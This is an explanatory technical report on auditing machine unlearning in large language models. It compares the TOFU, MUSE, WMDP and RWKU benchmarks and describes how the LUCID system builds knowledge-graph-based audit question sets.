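# Building audit datasets for LLM unlearning, and the limits of existing unlearning benchmarks

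## What is unlearning meant to achieve, and what does an audit set test?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen data, while keeping the rest. The idea is older than large language models: Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to privacy regulation and to early work on removing single training examples. Unlearning is harder in language models because their knowledge is stored in billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts slightly with every passage of text. Nobody can look up the parameters that hold a given sentence and delete them like a row in a database. Developers therefore alter the model as a whole and then question it to check whether the knowledge is gone, so the result depends on which questions they ask.

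Suppose an author asks a developer to remove the Harry Potter books from a model. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this case in a benchmark for unlearning. The developer first has to turn the request into data. The text of the novels becomes the forget set, the data or facts to remove. Because it is running text, it is also a forget corpus. The developer also needs a retain set, the data or facts the model should keep, which here consists of articles from a fan-written encyclopedia of the series. An unlearning method then takes the trained model, the forget set and usually the retain set, and produces an unlearned model.

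In the last step, the audit, an auditor asks the unlearned model questions and compares its replies with reference answers. One question is what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the reference answer is that there is more in the frying pan. The questions and reference answers together form the audit set, which is distinct from the data used for unlearning. The unlearning method uses the novels, while the audit set covers a sample of what a reader of the novels would know.

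People want unlearning for privacy, copyright and safety reasons. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets individuals demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often read it as covering trained models too, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that this reading is still disputed. Enforcement has settled little so far. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, report that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, and that a court later overturned the decision. Copyright is a second source of pressure, and several newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. The safety motive doesn't depend on anyone owning the data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove knowledge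 that would help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They argue that a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it even when a user gets past its refusals.

### The retrained reference

Unlearning is usually judged against the retrained reference, the model a developer would get by repeating the same training procedure on everything except the forget set. Exact unlearning means producing a model equivalent to this reference. In Xu and colleagues' notation, a training algorithm $A$ turns a dataset $D$ into parameters, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the rest of $D$. Training involves chance, so $A$ yields a distribution over models. An unlearning method $U$ is exact if $U(A(D), D_f)$ has the same distribution as $A(D_r)$. Matching the retrained reference on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition, so no audit set can prove exact unlearning by itself.

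Most unlearning methods for language models have a weaker goal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) formulates the task as finding, among the output distributions a method can reach, the one closest to the reference's distribution $p^*$.

Retraining would achieve exact unlearning by construction, but developers of large models can rarely afford it. Each run repeats nearly all of the previous one's work, and new requests keep arriving. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. If the developer has 30 days to satisfy each request, one retraining run cannot cover both. Dividing the data into shards and retraining only the affected part costs less, but it requires a special training pipeline from the start, which Lizzo and Heck consider impractical once a model is already trained and deployed. Even with enough money, the retain set for a proper retraining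 run would be uncertain, because it is difficult to locate every relevant passage in a massive training corpus, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by using a stand-in for the retrained model. Lee and colleagues start with a model that has not been trained on the Harry Potter novels and fine-tune two copies of it, which means training them further on a small dataset. One copy is trained on both the forget and retain sets, and the other on the retain set only. The retain-only copy serves as the retrained reference, and it still scores 28.9 out of 100 on questions about the novels, compared with 59.4 for the copy trained on them. On a parallel collection of BBC news articles, the scores are 33.1 and 63.9.

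These scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, so a lucky guess or a stock phrase gets some credit. Yuan and colleagues saw the same effect on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. A model that had never seen the forget set reached an average overlap of 0.41 out of 1, although a second model classified 74% of its answers as hallucinations. The target after unlearning is therefore the score of a model that never saw the forget set, which may be well above zero. A model that scores zero may have stopped giving usable answers to anything.

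### Documents or knowledge

The retrained reference fits a request to remove the influence of particular documents. But people often want to remove a piece of knowledge wherever it came from, and the two aims can call for different answers to the same question.

The fact that Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School appears in the novels and would appear in any encyclopedia of the series. If the aim of unlearning is to remove the influence of the novels, the unlearned model should still answer "Hogwarts", because a model retrained on the encyclopedia without the novels would do so. If the aim is to remove the fact itself, the unlearned model should no longer give that answer.

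Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, call these aims marginal and full information unlearning. They imagine a model trained on a *New York Times* article and a *Washington Post* article about the same event, where the developer has permission to use only the *Post* article. Marginal unlearning removes only the phrasing, style and content unique to the *Times* article, while full unlearning also removes the facts the two articles share. To measure the marginal information, they compare the model's average next-word predictions on retain text with its average predictions on retain and forget text pooled. The measure is zero when the two distributions match, which they take to mean that the forget text adds nothing new.

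They argue that marginal unlearning is what people naturally mean by the term, and that full removal would needlessly discard information the model holds lawfully. This argument is persuasive for copyright, because US copyright protects an author's expression and not the facts in it. It is much less persuasive for hazardous knowledge, because a developer who wants to remove a method for making a pathogen gains little if the model can still reproduce the method after learning it from a second source.

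Some unlearning requests do not identify any documents. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) draws its main distinction between requests to forget particular text sequences and requests to remove all knowledge about an entity, such as a person. Xu, Du and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that the records behind a fact may also be unknown. The developer then has no definite set of documents to leave out when retraining, so the auditor has to specify directly what the model should no longer know.

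Deleting documents may not remove the knowledge from a model, even when the developer finds all of them. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained on many telephone numbers could still generate a particular number after every record of it has been removed from the training data. An image model retrained without copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something close to him. They distinguish this kind of removal from suppression, in which the developer makes an output less likely or filters it without removing the underlying information, and neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other.

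*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adopts the document view for LUCID, a system for generating audit sets. On this view, a model should retain a fact after unlearning if it also appears in the retain set, and an audit should not penalize the model for knowing it.

### Text, facts and traces

An audit can look for different kinds of information that a model may retain from the same book. To test for verbatim text, the auditor gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. To test for factual knowledge, the auditor asks questions that the model could answer in its own words.

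The remaining possibility is that the model still reveals that the document was in its training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing a disease, where proof that a patient's record was in the training data would by itself link the patient to the disease. Membership inference attacks test for this by using the fact that models tend to predict their training text unusually well. Unlearning fails such a test if the model still predicts the record too well, because the record's influence remains. It can also fail if the model predicts the record abnormally badly, which suggests that someone has treated this record differently from others.

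The same model can score very differently on verbatim recall and on knowledge. On the BBC articles, one of the methods described below (NPO with GDR) cut the verbatim score from 58.4 to 1.2, far below the retrained reference's 20.8. The score on knowledge questions fell only from 63.9 to 54.6, while the reference scored 33.1. The unlearned model had almost stopped reciting the articles but could still answer many questions about them. That result might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted a fact removed. From here on, this report deals with factual knowledge.

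### The methods under audit

Four methods recur in the audit results, all of which change the model's parameters.

Training normally lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. Gradient ascent (GA) instead raises the loss on the forget set, which makes that text less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so GA has no natural stopping point and can severely damage unrelated abilities.

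Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced as a drop-in fix for GA, adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse ones, namely the answers in the forget set, and minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a setting. The push against an answer is $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$ times that of GA: it starts at full strength, when $r = 1$, and weakens as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in MUSE, it is still about two thirds of GA's when the answer has become a thousand times less probable, so the brake is gentle.

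In the task vector method, the developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, subtracts the original model's parameters from the copy's, and then subtracts that difference from the original model's parameters.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. It trains the model so that forget text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while retain text produces nearly the same activations as before. Li and colleagues introduced the method, which has also been called CUT, in their work on hazardous knowledge.

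GA and NPO do not protect the retain set by themselves, so developers often add a second term to the loss. Gradient descent on the retain set (GDR) continues ordinary training on retain text during unlearning. KL divergence minimisation on the retain set (KLR) penalises changes from the original model's next-word probabilities on retain text. The added term can also preserve knowledge of the forget set. On the BBC articles, GA alone scored zero on questions about both sets. Adding KLR raised the retain score to 44.8, against 55.2 before unlearning, but it also raised the forget score to 50.2, well above the reference.

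### Scoring an answer

Auditors have thousands of answers to mark, so they rely on automatic scores. ROUGE recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The common variant, ROUGE-L, requires the words to appear in the same order, though other words may come between them. The entailment score uses a second model to check whether the two answers agree in meaning.

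An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how ROUGE recall and entailment differ. The question is how many novels an invented author has published. The reference answer is "Yevgeny Grimkov has published nine novels till date", and an unlearned model gave the same sentence with "five" in place of "nine", followed by some made-up titles. Seven of the eight reference words appear in order, so the ROUGE recall is 7/8, or 0.875. The made-up titles don't lower the score, because recall counts only the words of the reference. An entailment model should label the pair a contradiction, since the author cannot have published both five novels and nine. Over a whole audit set, the entailment score is the proportion of pairs labelled "entailment".

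Jiang and colleagues use both measures to count memorisation cases, which are individual audit questions whose answers they score as showing that the model retains the fact. One count requires a ROUGE recall of exactly 1, and the other relies on the entailment model's judgement. The Grimkov reply is not a case under the first and should not be one under the second, but it would still contribute a score of 0.875 to an average of ROUGE scores.

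## How were the widely used benchmarks built, and what do they leave out?

An unlearning benchmark combines a forget set, a retain set, audit questions and scores so that researchers can compare methods on the same task. Four of the best-known benchmarks appeared in 2024: TOFU in January, WMDP in March, RWKU in June and MUSE in July. Researchers still use them, though they are old for this field. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning algorithms. The experiments in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) use WMDP with its original forget corpora and the same retain text. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) cites TOFU, WMDP and RWKU, which is weaker evidence of use than an experiment.

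The benchmarks differ most in where their facts come from. The source of the facts largely determines whether anyone can build a retrained reference model and what a low score on the forget questions can mean.

### TOFU

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* from invented facts so that each fact would have exactly one known source. They prompted GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. The pairs themselves are the training data and are not drawn from a longer text.

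The prompt fixed each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance. An earlier trial with 50 authors and a looser prompt had produced people who were too alike. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model that had read nothing about such authors could still answer many questions about them correctly by giving the typical answer.

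Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. ROUGE recall on a sample of the questions rose from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2 and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi. The starting values again reflect partial credit for word overlap.

In the unlearning task, the developer has to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which means 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 questions. The remaining authors form the retain set. Producing a retrained reference takes little compute here, because it only requires fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the retain authors. Two further sets of questions, about real authors and general world facts, check for damage further away from the forget set. When Maini and colleagues unlearned the 5% split from Llama-2 with gradient ascent and a retain term, scores dropped sharply on the retained authors, dropped less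 on real authors, and hardly moved on world facts.

The benchmark summarises such damage in one "model utility" score, the harmonic mean of nine numbers (three metrics on each of the three sets). Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean is low whenever one of its inputs is very low. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

### The Truth Ratio and forget quality

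After unlearning, a model may no longer give the right answer and yet still assign it a higher probability than the alternatives. To catch this, Maini and colleagues introduced the Truth Ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $\hat{a}_1$ to $\hat{a}_5$ are five false answers with similar wording. $|a|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes. The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, since length alone would otherwise make long answers less probable. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact original wording unusually probable.

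One TOFU question is about the genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrased correct answer ends in "Historical Fiction", and one false answer ends in "Romance". If the per-token probability is 0.6 for the correct paraphrase and averages 0.15 over the false answers, the Truth Ratio is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, which suggests that the model knows the fact. A model with no preference would have a ratio near 1.

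A single ratio is hard to interpret, because a model that was never trained on text about Montenegro may still give one genre a higher probability than another. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the ratio for every forget question with both the unlearned model and the retrained reference. They compare the two sets of values using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

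In an example with five questions, the unlearned model's ratios are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the reference's are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. For each cut-off, the auditor calculates the share of each model's ratios at or below it. At a cut-off of 0.6, the shares are four out of five for the unlearned model and one out of five for the reference. The difference between these shares, 0.6, is the largest at any cut-off, so it is the test statistic $D$.

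The next step turns $D$ into a p-value, roughly the probability of seeing a gap this wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When both models answer the same $n$ questions, the formula Maini and colleagues use simplifies to

$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

With five questions and $D = 0.6$, $p$ is 0.33. This is far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference between the models is not significant. TOFU calls this p-value "forget quality", and a high value counts as good forgetting.

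Under this formula, forget quality also depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 from the reference gives a p-value of 0.40 with the 40 questions of the 1% split, which passes, but about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions of the 10% split, which fails badly. A high p-value on the 1% split may therefore only mean that 40 questions are too few to reveal the difference.

Even on the small split, which requires forgetting two authors, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried raised Llama-2's p-value above 0.01. Some models reached high p-values on the larger splits, but they had become unusable. One unlearned model answered a question about an author's future plans with a fragment that ended in "running running running".

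Such a model can still score well on forget quality. If it outputs gibberish, it may assign similarly tiny probabilities to true and false answers, and its Truth Ratios can then resemble those of a model that was never trained on the facts. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this, which is one reason they always report forget quality together with model utility.

TOFU's more basic limitation is that its audit questions are also its forget set, so an unlearning method trains on the same questions it is later tested with. Maini and colleagues worry that unlearning might only change a model's behaviour around particular queries, but the Truth Ratio varies only the wording of the answers, not the questions. Good results on TOFU are therefore weak evidence that a different question would not bring the fact back. Every fact also has a single source by design, so the benchmark cannot be used to test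 how a method handles facts that several sources share.

### MUSE

Lee and colleagues started from real text instead. Their News corpus consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, too late to be in the training data of Llama-2, the base model they used. They randomly divided the articles into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a holdout set that no model trains on. The Books corpus, which uses ICLM-7B as the base model, pairs the Harry Potter novels, at 1.1 million tokens, with a retain set of 0.5 million tokens from the Harry Potter FanWiki, a fan encyclopedia. By comparison, TOFU's whole dataset has about 0.15 million tokens.

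Three of MUSE's six criteria reflect what the data's owner would want, and correspond to the tests for verbatim text, factual knowledge and traces of training described earlier. The other three matter to the company that runs the model: whether the model keeps its knowledge of the retain set, whether the method can handle large forget sets, and whether it can handle several removal requests in a row. To test the last two, Lee and colleagues enlarged the News forget set to 3.3 million tokens and split it into four successive requests. For gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, the score on retain questions tended to fall as the forget set grew and as requests accumulated.

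Lee and colleagues generated the knowledge questions automatically. They cut each corpus into excerpts of 2,048 tokens. For each question, they drew one excerpt at random and prompted GPT-4o to write a question answerable only from that excerpt, along with a short answer copied from it word for word. They discarded any pair whose answer did not appear in the excerpt.

This check confirms that the answer is in the text, but not that it fits the question. One example in the paper is about the spell used to open things, and its reference answer is "Portuguese". The encyclopedia passage mentions the Portuguese for "open", so the pair passes the check. A model that correctly named the spell would get no credit.

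The random draw also has a drawback, because some of the roughly 540 excerpts from the novels may not produce a question. The paper does not state how many questions there are, but its confidence intervals imply an upper limit. The retrained reference averages 28.9 on the Books questions, with a 95% interval from 22.1 to 35.7. Scores between 0 and 100 with that average could hardly produce so wide an interval from more than about 170 questions, so most of the excerpts cannot have contributed any.

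MUSE's main advantage is that it has a retrained reference model for real text. The reference scores well above zero, with 28.9 on the Books questions and 33.1 on News, compared with 59.4 and 63.9 for the original model.

A model that never trained on the forget set can still score above zero on questions about it, partly because the metric gives partial credit. For a News question about who will moderate a Twitter event with the politician Ron DeSantis, the reference answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". The wrong answer "tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" would match two of the four words and score 50. The model can also learn relevant facts from the retain set. Random division can put one article about a running story in the forget set and another in the retain set, and the fan encyclopedia describes the same characters and events as the novels. Finally, the base model has general knowledge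 of its own, since training data that leaves out the novels may still include summaries or reviews of them.

The useful part of the scale is therefore only about 30 points wide, from the original model down to the reference, and each score is uncertain by six or seven points either way, so small differences between methods mean little. Even a forget score that matches the reference can mislead. On News, gradient ascent with GDR scored 31.0 on the forget questions, close to the reference's 33.1, but only 27.3 on the retain questions, where the reference scored 55.0. Its forget score was close to the reference's largely because the model had become worse at answering questions in general.

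The retain scores are not a fully independent check either. Lee and colleagues followed good practice in keeping the retain text used during unlearning separate from the retain text behind the questions, but they also used the score on those questions to decide when to stop unlearning, so the audit set influenced the models it was used to evaluate.

### WMDP

Li and colleagues had academics and consultants in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry write the questions for WMDP. These specialists first described the steps an attacker would take, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about the knowledge each step requires. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the dataset cost more than $200,000 to develop. An early version has 4,157 questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry). The conference version has 3,668,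 as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run copy on a UK government code site.

A public list of questions about weapons could help an attacker. The experts who wrote WMDP's questions therefore asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, and removed anything they considered sensitive. This makes WMDP a proxy. To test how good a proxy it is, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one subject and one unlearning method.

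WMDP separates the audit from the unlearning far more strictly than TOFU does. The unlearning method never has access to the questions and works instead on forget corpora, which are research papers for biology and GitHub documents for cybersecurity. The separation is weaker in biology than it first appears, because the corpus consists of papers that the experts used to write the questions. A method could do well by removing what is in those papers while leaving related knowledge from other papers in place. Li and colleagues did no unlearning for chemistry because they doubted that the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability.

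The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the hazardous subjects. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but their method worked better with a retain set clearly different from the forget set, since similar material could teach the model the hazardous knowledge again. They measured what the model keeps with MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. After unlearning with CUT, the early form of RMU, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it had large losses in the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set, introductory virology and computer security. Wikitext does little to help the method distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

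Li and colleagues compare the scores with 25%, the result of random guessing, rather than with the scores of a retrained model. A model trained without any of the hazardous papers would probably score above 25%, because ordinary knowledge of biology is enough to rule out some of the wrong options. That matters little if the developer wants the knowledge gone whatever its source. But a model that scores near 25% may lack the knowledge, or it may have lost the ability to handle multiple-choice questions on the topic. The format also tests only whether a model can pick the right option, not what it would write if a user asked for an explanation.

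### RWKU

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) dropped the supplied corpora. They note that finding every passage behind a fact is difficult, and that handing over private text to have it removed risks new leaks. An unlearning method receives only the model and the name of a target, such as Stephen King. The targets are 200 real people, chosen from a list of famous people ranked by Wikipedia page views.

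Most methods still need some text to train against, so Jin and colleagues had the model write its own descriptions of the person to be forgotten. With gradient ascent on Llama 3, this text lowered the average score on the forget questions from 79.6 to 41.9, compared with 41.4 for Wikipedia text. The self-written text also did less damage to related knowledge.

GPT-4 wrote the questions from passages on each person's Wikipedia page. Jin and colleagues tested them on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, kept only those it answered correctly, and checked the format by hand. The result is 13,131 forget questions, of which 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 are ordinary questions and 6,984 are adversarial. The adversarial questions use nine methods to elicit the answer, such as adding a hint, switching to another language or giving the model a role to play.

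Filtering the questions ensures that the model has something to forget, which MUSE and TOFU achieve by fine-tuning. But it also ties the audit set to one model. Before any unlearning, Llama 3 scored 76.4 on the ordinary questions, while Phi-3, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 47.4. Many of the questions test knowledge Phi-3 never had, and the audit set would leave out facts that only Phi-3 knew.

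RWKU's strongest feature is its variety of question types. Rejection tuning, an unlearning method that trains the model to reply that it does not know the answer, cut Llama 3's score on ordinary questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. An auditor who used only ordinary questions would have concluded that the model had forgotten most of what it knew about the people it was meant to forget.

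Instead of a retain corpus, RWKU has 11,379 questions about neighbouring knowledge, drawn from the pages linked from each person's Wikipedia article. After Stephen King is unlearned, a model should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. This separation was difficult to achieve with the methods tested. NPO lowered Llama 3's score on ordinary forget questions to 21.0, but also lowered its score on ordinary neighbour questions from 85.3 to 69.9.

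RWKU has no retrained reference either, and building one would require finding and removing every mention of a world-famous person from a large model's training data. Jin and colleagues treat lower forget scores as better. By that standard, the best result on Llama 3 came from in-context unlearning, with a score of 1.9 on ordinary questions. This method leaves the parameters unchanged and only instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. A model trained without any text about Stephen King would probably score higher, since it could still guess that he is American or writes in English.

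### The four designs compared

| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | 200 invented authors | BBC articles; Harry Potter novels | Research papers on biology; GitHub documents on cybersecurity | 200 famous people; no corpus supplied |
| Who wrote the questions | GPT-4, from preset attributes | GPT-4o, from randomly drawn excerpts | Human experts | GPT-4, from Wikipedia; filtered with Llama 3 |
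| Number of questions | 4,000, of which 40, 200 or 400 are in the forget set | Not stated | 4,157 at first, later 3,668 | 13,131 on the targets, 11,379 on neighbouring knowledge |
| Retain set | The remaining invented authors | Other BBC articles; Harry Potter FanWiki | Wikitext | No corpus; neighbour questions and general tests |
| Retrained reference | Yes | Yes | No; random guessing (25%) | No; lower is better |
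| Blind spot | The method trains on the audit questions, and each fact has only one source | Random excerpts leave much of the corpus untested, and the retain set can repeat facts from the forget set | A low score cannot separate missing knowledge from a failure to handle the questions | Nobody knows what a model without the knowledge would score, and the questions cover only what one model could recall |

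## How does a knowledge graph turn a text corpus into audit questions?

LUCID is meant to fix two gaps in MUSE, untested text and facts repeated in the retain set, by listing the facts in a corpus before generating questions. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) first described the system as HANKER in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal*, then renamed it LUCID in the March 2026 conference paper, keeping the same three stages. LUCID extracts facts from the forget and retain corpora, drops the forget facts that also appear in the retain corpus, and has a language model write questions about each fact that remains.

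The extracted facts form a knowledge graph, which stores them as entities joined by named relations. Formally, a knowledge graph is

$$\mathcal{G} = \langle \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{F} \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of entities, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of relations and $\mathcal{F}$ a set of facts. Each fact is a triple $(e_1, r, e_2)$ made of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. In the triple (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School), the order matters, because the school does not attend Harry. In a drawing of the graph, each entity would be a point and each fact an arrow from head to tail, so researchers also call the facts "edges".

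A knowledge graph is useful to an auditor mainly because its triples can be counted, and a program can go through them one at a time. A novel, for example, has no agreed number of facts, so nobody can work out what share of it 100 questions test. However, the count of triples is only meaningful if they represent the text well.

### Extracting the triples

LUCID first cuts each corpus into short passages and resolves coreference (works out who or what each pronoun or description refers to). Without coreference resolution, the sentence "He attends Hogwarts" would produce a fact about someone called "he". In *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (2025), a different extraction system found fewer than half the facts in biomedical text when it ran without such preprocessing.

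A model called REBEL-large then extracts the triples. Huguet Cabot and Navigli (2021), in *REBEL*, treated extraction as a kind of translation, with an ordinary sentence as the input and a list of triples as the output. If $x$ is the sentence and $y$ is the list written out as a string of tokens, the model generates $y$ one token at a time, with probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x).$$

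Each new token depends on the sentence and on everything the model has already written. Their example is a sentence about "This Must Be the Place", a song by the new wave band Talking Heads, released in November 1983 as the second single from the band's fifth album, *Speaking in Tongues*. The sentence corresponds to four triples:

- (This Must Be the Place, performer, Talking Heads)
- (This Must Be the Place, part of, Speaking in Tongues)
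- (Talking Heads, genre, new wave)
- (Speaking in Tongues, performer, Talking Heads)

These four triples omit the release date, the song's place among the singles and the album's place among the band's albums, so an audit set built only from them would miss those details.

The kinds of facts REBEL looks for depend on its training data. Huguet Cabot and Navigli matched the linked names in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looked up the relations recorded there for each pair of names. A sentence can mention a husband and wife without stating that they are married, so the researchers used a second model to score whether the text supported each triple and kept only triples that scored above 0.75. The final training set has about 880,000 triples and uses the 220 most frequent relations.

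Those relations suit encyclopedia entries better than novels. For example, one MUSE question is about what Aunt Petunia tells her son about the frying pan, which is hard to express as a database relation between two entities. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts, avoids triples for this reason. One of its example questions is about the condition that left Erika Nordby without a heartbeat for two hours before she was revived.

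REBEL also misses many facts that would fit its format. In *Overcoming the Generalization Limits of SLM Finetuning for Shape-Based Extraction* (2025), it found only 54% of the expected facts, although 83% of the facts it returned were correct. It handled only a small number of relations well. Because REBEL generates text instead of marking words in the sentence, it can also output names that are not in the sentence. In a test on maintenance records described in *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025), a sample of REBEL's output contained three entities that did not appear in the text.

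### Removing the shared facts

Running REBEL on both corpora gives a forget graph $\mathcal{G}_{\text{fgt}}$ and a retain graph $\mathcal{G}_{\text{ret}}$. LUCID finds the triples that appear in both and removes them from the forget graph:

$$E_{\text{conf}} = E(\mathcal{G}_{\text{fgt}}) \cap E(\mathcal{G}_{\text{ret}}), \qquad \mathcal{G}_{\text{test}} = \mathcal{G}_{\text{fgt}} \setminus E_{\text{conf}}.$$

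Here $E(\mathcal{G})$ is the set of triples in a graph. Suppose the forget graph contains (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School) and (Harry Potter, owns, Hedwig), and the retain graph contains only the triple about the school. Then $E_{\text{conf}}$ contains the school triple, and the test graph keeps only the triple about Hedwig, Harry's owl. Two triples match only if both entities and the relation are identical. Jiang and colleagues call this an approximation, since identical triples can mean different things in different contexts.

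### Writing the questions

The last stage uses DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For every triple in the test graph, LUCID gives the model the triple together with the passage it came from, and the model returns questions with reference answers. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Extract a graph from the forget corpus.
2. Extract a graph from the retain corpus.
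3. Go through the forget graph one triple at a time, and copy a triple to the test graph only if the retain graph does not contain it.
4. For each triple in the test graph, retrieve its source passage.
5. Insert the triple and the passage into a fixed prompt and send it to DeepSeek-V3.
6. Add the resulting questions and reference answers to the audit set.

Jiang and colleagues prompt the model for up to five questions about the relationship between the two entities. Each question must have a single correct answer and be answerable from the passage alone. The answer may be the tail entity, the relation itself, or "specific details that establish this relationship". The last option allows questions about information that the triple does not contain.

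The prompt gives DeepSeek-V3 one worked example to imitate, and this already happens in that example. Its passage describes Lent in the Greek Orthodox Church as a period of fasting and spiritual reflection that begins on Clean Monday and lasts 40 days. The triple is (Lent, religion, Greek Orthodox). The first sample question asks which denomination observes a 40-day Lent beginning on Clean Monday, and the reference answer is "Greek Orthodox". The model has to supply the tail of the triple, so this question does test the fact.

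Many churches observe Lent, so without the added details, a question about which religion it belongs to would have several right answers. But the mention of Clean Monday is also a clue, because a model that associates the name with Orthodox Christianity could answer correctly without having memorized the passage.

The second sample question is "In the Greek Orthodox tradition, what is the length of the Lent period?", and the reference answer is "40 days". The triple does not include the length of Lent, which would need its own triple, such as (Lent, duration, 40 days). The question also reveals the fact in the original triple, because it presupposes that the Greek Orthodox tradition has a Lent.

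This matters for coverage, the share of facts in the forget corpus that at least one audit question tests. A model could answer "40 days" from general knowledge of Lent, so its answer, right or wrong, is not evidence of whether it remembers which church the passage was about. The triple is covered only because DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the first question. Jiang and colleagues argue that going through every triple guarantees a minimum level of coverage, but that is true only if at least one question per triple asks about the fact itself, which the prompt does not require.

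Questions about details outside the triple are probably common. A triple has three parts, so it allows at most three direct questions, one for each part. LUCID produced about 4.1 questions per triple, so at least 27% of its questions must either reword another question or ask about something outside the triple.

Such questions can test facts REBEL missed, such as dates and quantities, but LUCID never compares these extra facts with the retain corpus. If the retain corpus also gives the length of Lent, the question about it stays in the audit set, even though LUCID would have removed a matching triple.

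### The resulting audit sets

Jiang and colleagues ran LUCID on both MUSE corpora, with the results below.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted from the forget corpus | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Facts left after removing shared ones | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Entities before removal | 21,058 | 21,523 |
| Entities after removal | 20,079 | 21,474 |
| Questions | 69,609 | 111,855 |
| Questions per remaining fact | 4.11 | 4.10 |

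By comparison, Jiang and colleagues put MUSE's own audit of the News corpus at only 100 questions.

Removal took out about a third of the facts in each corpus but very few entities. The Books graph lost 13,869 facts and only 49 of its 21,523 entities. Audit questions can therefore still cover nearly every character, place and object in the graph, but the average entity now appears in 2.5 facts, down from 3.8.

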